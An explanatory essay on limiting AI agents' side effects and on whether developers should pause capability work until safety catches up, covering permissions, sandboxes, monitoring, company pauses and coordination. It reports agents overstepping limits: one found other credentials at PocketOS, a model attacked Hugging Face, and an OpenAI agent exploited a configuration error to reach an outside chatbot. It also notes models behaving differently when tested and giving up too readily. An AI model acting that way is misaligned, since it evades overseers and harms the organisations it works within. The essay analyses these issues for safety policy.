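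The harness should control when an agent asks the user, because agents judge this poorly. In the experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Claude Opus 4.7 also rarely questioned whether it was authorised to act.

A check for irreversible changes misses some kinds of harm, such as reading a stranger's personal information, which changes nothing. Narrow permissions can prevent this by giving each tool call only the access it needs. They barely limit an agent that fixes one program, but one that has to settle a disputed invoice may need several systems, and someone has to grant access to each. Permissions also fail if the agent can find other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did.

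An isolated test environment preserves more of the agent's ability. The agent can make any change to a copy of the files, and a person checks the changes before applying them. This suits software and documents, but an agent can't answer a customer or repair a live system if it can only work on a copy. Developers also add automated monitoring, which can stop an agent partway through a task.

These limits will sometimes leave an agent unable to finish its task, and the risk of side effects then depends largely on what it tries next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small agents that keep repeating failed commands, warns that stopping this repetition makes them more persistent. An agent that keeps trying new commands may do more damage than one that repeats a failed command, so it still needs a step limit and confirmation for actions with side effects.

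Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Some evidence suggests that permission to fail helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents are safer when they selectively quit, and Anthropic's research model gave up in every replay in which its instructions allowed it to.

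Rules that limit side effects leave some work unfinished, including tasks that a harmless workaround would have completed. An agent can also learn to give up too easily, as Anthropic suspected of the Mythos 5 version that it trained with alignment environments. But if the agent reports honestly what stopped it, the user can grant the missing permission and let it try again, so a rule that was too strict often only delays the task.

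## Whether capability should wait for safety

Some researchers want developers to delay new models if the rules that keep agents from doing harm can't keep up with what those models can do. Others would keep building while safeguards improve, and some would focus on making society less vulnerable to harm from AI, however fast it advances.

### Slow down, carry on or prepare

The main argument for slowing down is that it gives researchers more time to make agents safer. If harm grows in proportion to the length of task an agent can handle, cutting the rate of harmful acts tenfold offsets only about a year of growth at the present pace. At half that pace, the same improvement would last two years, giving researchers an extra year to find the next one. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports on an open letter that goes further and calls for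 a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable.

A delay can also do harm. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, expects advanced AI to speed up the development of medicines, and patients who die during a pause can't benefit from drugs that arrive after it. People who would continue development also think present safeguards are good enough, or soon will be. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. That condition may be hard to meet, since Anthropic admitted in the same report that its monitoring missed some of what agents did.

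The case for strengthening defences begins with the spread of dangerous abilities. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that models developed around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. If so, a pause at a few companies would only delay the danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

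Better security would help against reckless agents as well as criminals, because both need a weakness to exploit when they break into a company. It would help less against an agent that destroys its own user's files with access the user gave it. It also isn't really an alternative to slowing down, because repairs take time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around its new capabilities.

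### Keeping a model from the public

In April, Anthropic offered its Claude model Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, in an attempt to use the defender's window. The Blaze lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners for the model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Such organisations maintain or depend on widely used software, so their repairs protect many other people. But the head start was short, because Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June.

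Such caution can look excessive afterwards. OpenAI called GPT-2 too risky to release in 2019, according to The Blaze, and later models have far surpassed it. The evidence for caution was stronger in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September but planned to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

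Limiting a release stops customers from misusing a model, but it does little to control the model's behavior inside the company that built it. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

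The sources are anonymous and the report gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how widespread these doubts are or how badly the models behaved. But Anthropic's reply supports part of the concern. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic may slow down even when that hurts the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model for more security work.

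### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own research several times in 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
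| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October | Announced that training and internal use had resumed, with no internet access during frontier training |

The attack prompted the August announcement, as did early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to having adequate safeguards while developing a model at that level, even if it never releases the model. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

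OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that during the pause, the company continued smaller training runs to study how models behave, and moved safety research to its more secure systems first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

They also failed to prevent another breach about a month later, on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task used a configuration error to query an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new rules, reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused for eleven days, investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

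OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use is riskier in one respect, because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

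A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide, which may have caused much of the delay in September. But for a breach like September's, OpenAI now stops the job automatically when monitors detect internet access.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks without an agreement with its rivals, but they are weaker evidence that one could stop for longer. OpenAI also acted after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the first serious failure were irreversible.

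### Whether rivals would wait

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. The company reasoned that if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others carry on, it may lose customers and influence to less careful companies, and the world may be no safer.

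Yet Anthropic's leaders support a coordinated slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of the leading AI companies. The letter warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

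The signatories want the means to slow down, not a slowdown itself, which helps explain why people who disagree about the danger could all sign. Leike and Barak, who are fairly optimistic about alignment, both signed, as did Hubinger, who is much more worried. A copy of the list from the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 267 who are anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

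A simple game shows how a company can favour a joint pause and refuse to pause alone. With invented values, a company's result depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does not solve it alone, because each side gains by breaking its word. A law that imposed a penalty of 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each side, whatever the other did.

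But if racing ahead alone is dangerous for the company too, the payoff for doing so might be 2 rather than 4. The company would then prefer to pause if it was confident that its rival had paused, so reliable inspection could be enough without a penalty. Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about how dangerous developers believe their own models are.

There is evidence that rivals will not wait. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without certain limits, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the government's response. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, doesn't think the company is cutting corners now, but eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes his fear that competition, including between the United States and China, could eventually push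 even a careful company to accept more risk.

The physicist Max Tegmark replies that the companies helped create this race. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic may also have made a joint pause harder by withdrawing its pledge, since a company's promise to stop on its own gives others a reason to believe it would keep to an agreement.

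Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with competitors could be difficult. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development.

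On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In the game, independent checks could help each side trust that the other had paused, but a statement of principle without them would not change the incentives.

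### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Leike and Pachocki hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Stopping capability development could therefore slow safety research too.

Suppose making today's systems safe would take 24 months with present models. A stronger model would take six months to build and would then double the speed of the research. If developers build it, researchers complete six months' worth of work during that time and the remaining 18 months' worth in nine months, finishing after 15 months instead of 24. For the last nine of those 15 months, however, people live with a stronger model whose safeguards are incomplete.

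The stronger model also has to be made safe. If this doubles the remaining work from 18 months to 36, the faster research finishes it in 18 months, and the total is again 24. Developers would have taken on the extra danger and saved no time. These numbers are invented, but in general a new model saves time only if it speeds up safety research by more than it adds to the work.

A pause also need not apply to every kind of research. OpenAI's August pause gave safety work priority, and researchers can study existing models. Lehane wants to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, which would also be possible at a slower pace. A pause would, however, rule out research on problems that appear only in models not yet built.

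### Deciding when safety has caught up

People agree more readily on the principle of pausing than on when to apply it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The proposal relies on the tests to determine which capabilities qualify, but those tests were still at an early stage when it was published.

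OpenAI's "Critical" level partly fills the gap. Because it measures what a model can do, a developer can use it to decide when to stop and add safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards are good enough to restart. Outside ratings don't settle this either. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek, but it covers company policies and practices, so it can't establish whether a particular model is safe.

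Restarting is easiest to justify when the fault is specific. After the September breach, OpenAI could find the configuration error, block it and test the block. It has no equivalent test for whether a model would respect a limit in an untested situation, and a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass without being safe.

People who oppose waiting can fairly object that, without a way to measure whether safety has caught up with capability, a pause could last indefinitely. But without such a measure, developers also can't show that it is safe to continue. The two sides disagree about who should have to prove their case.

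In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous for AI. A company that writes and judges its own safety case has a commercial interest in accepting it. Lehane acknowledges that frontier developers largely set their own rules, and he wants governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. He writes that developers should meet those bars even if doing so slows them down.
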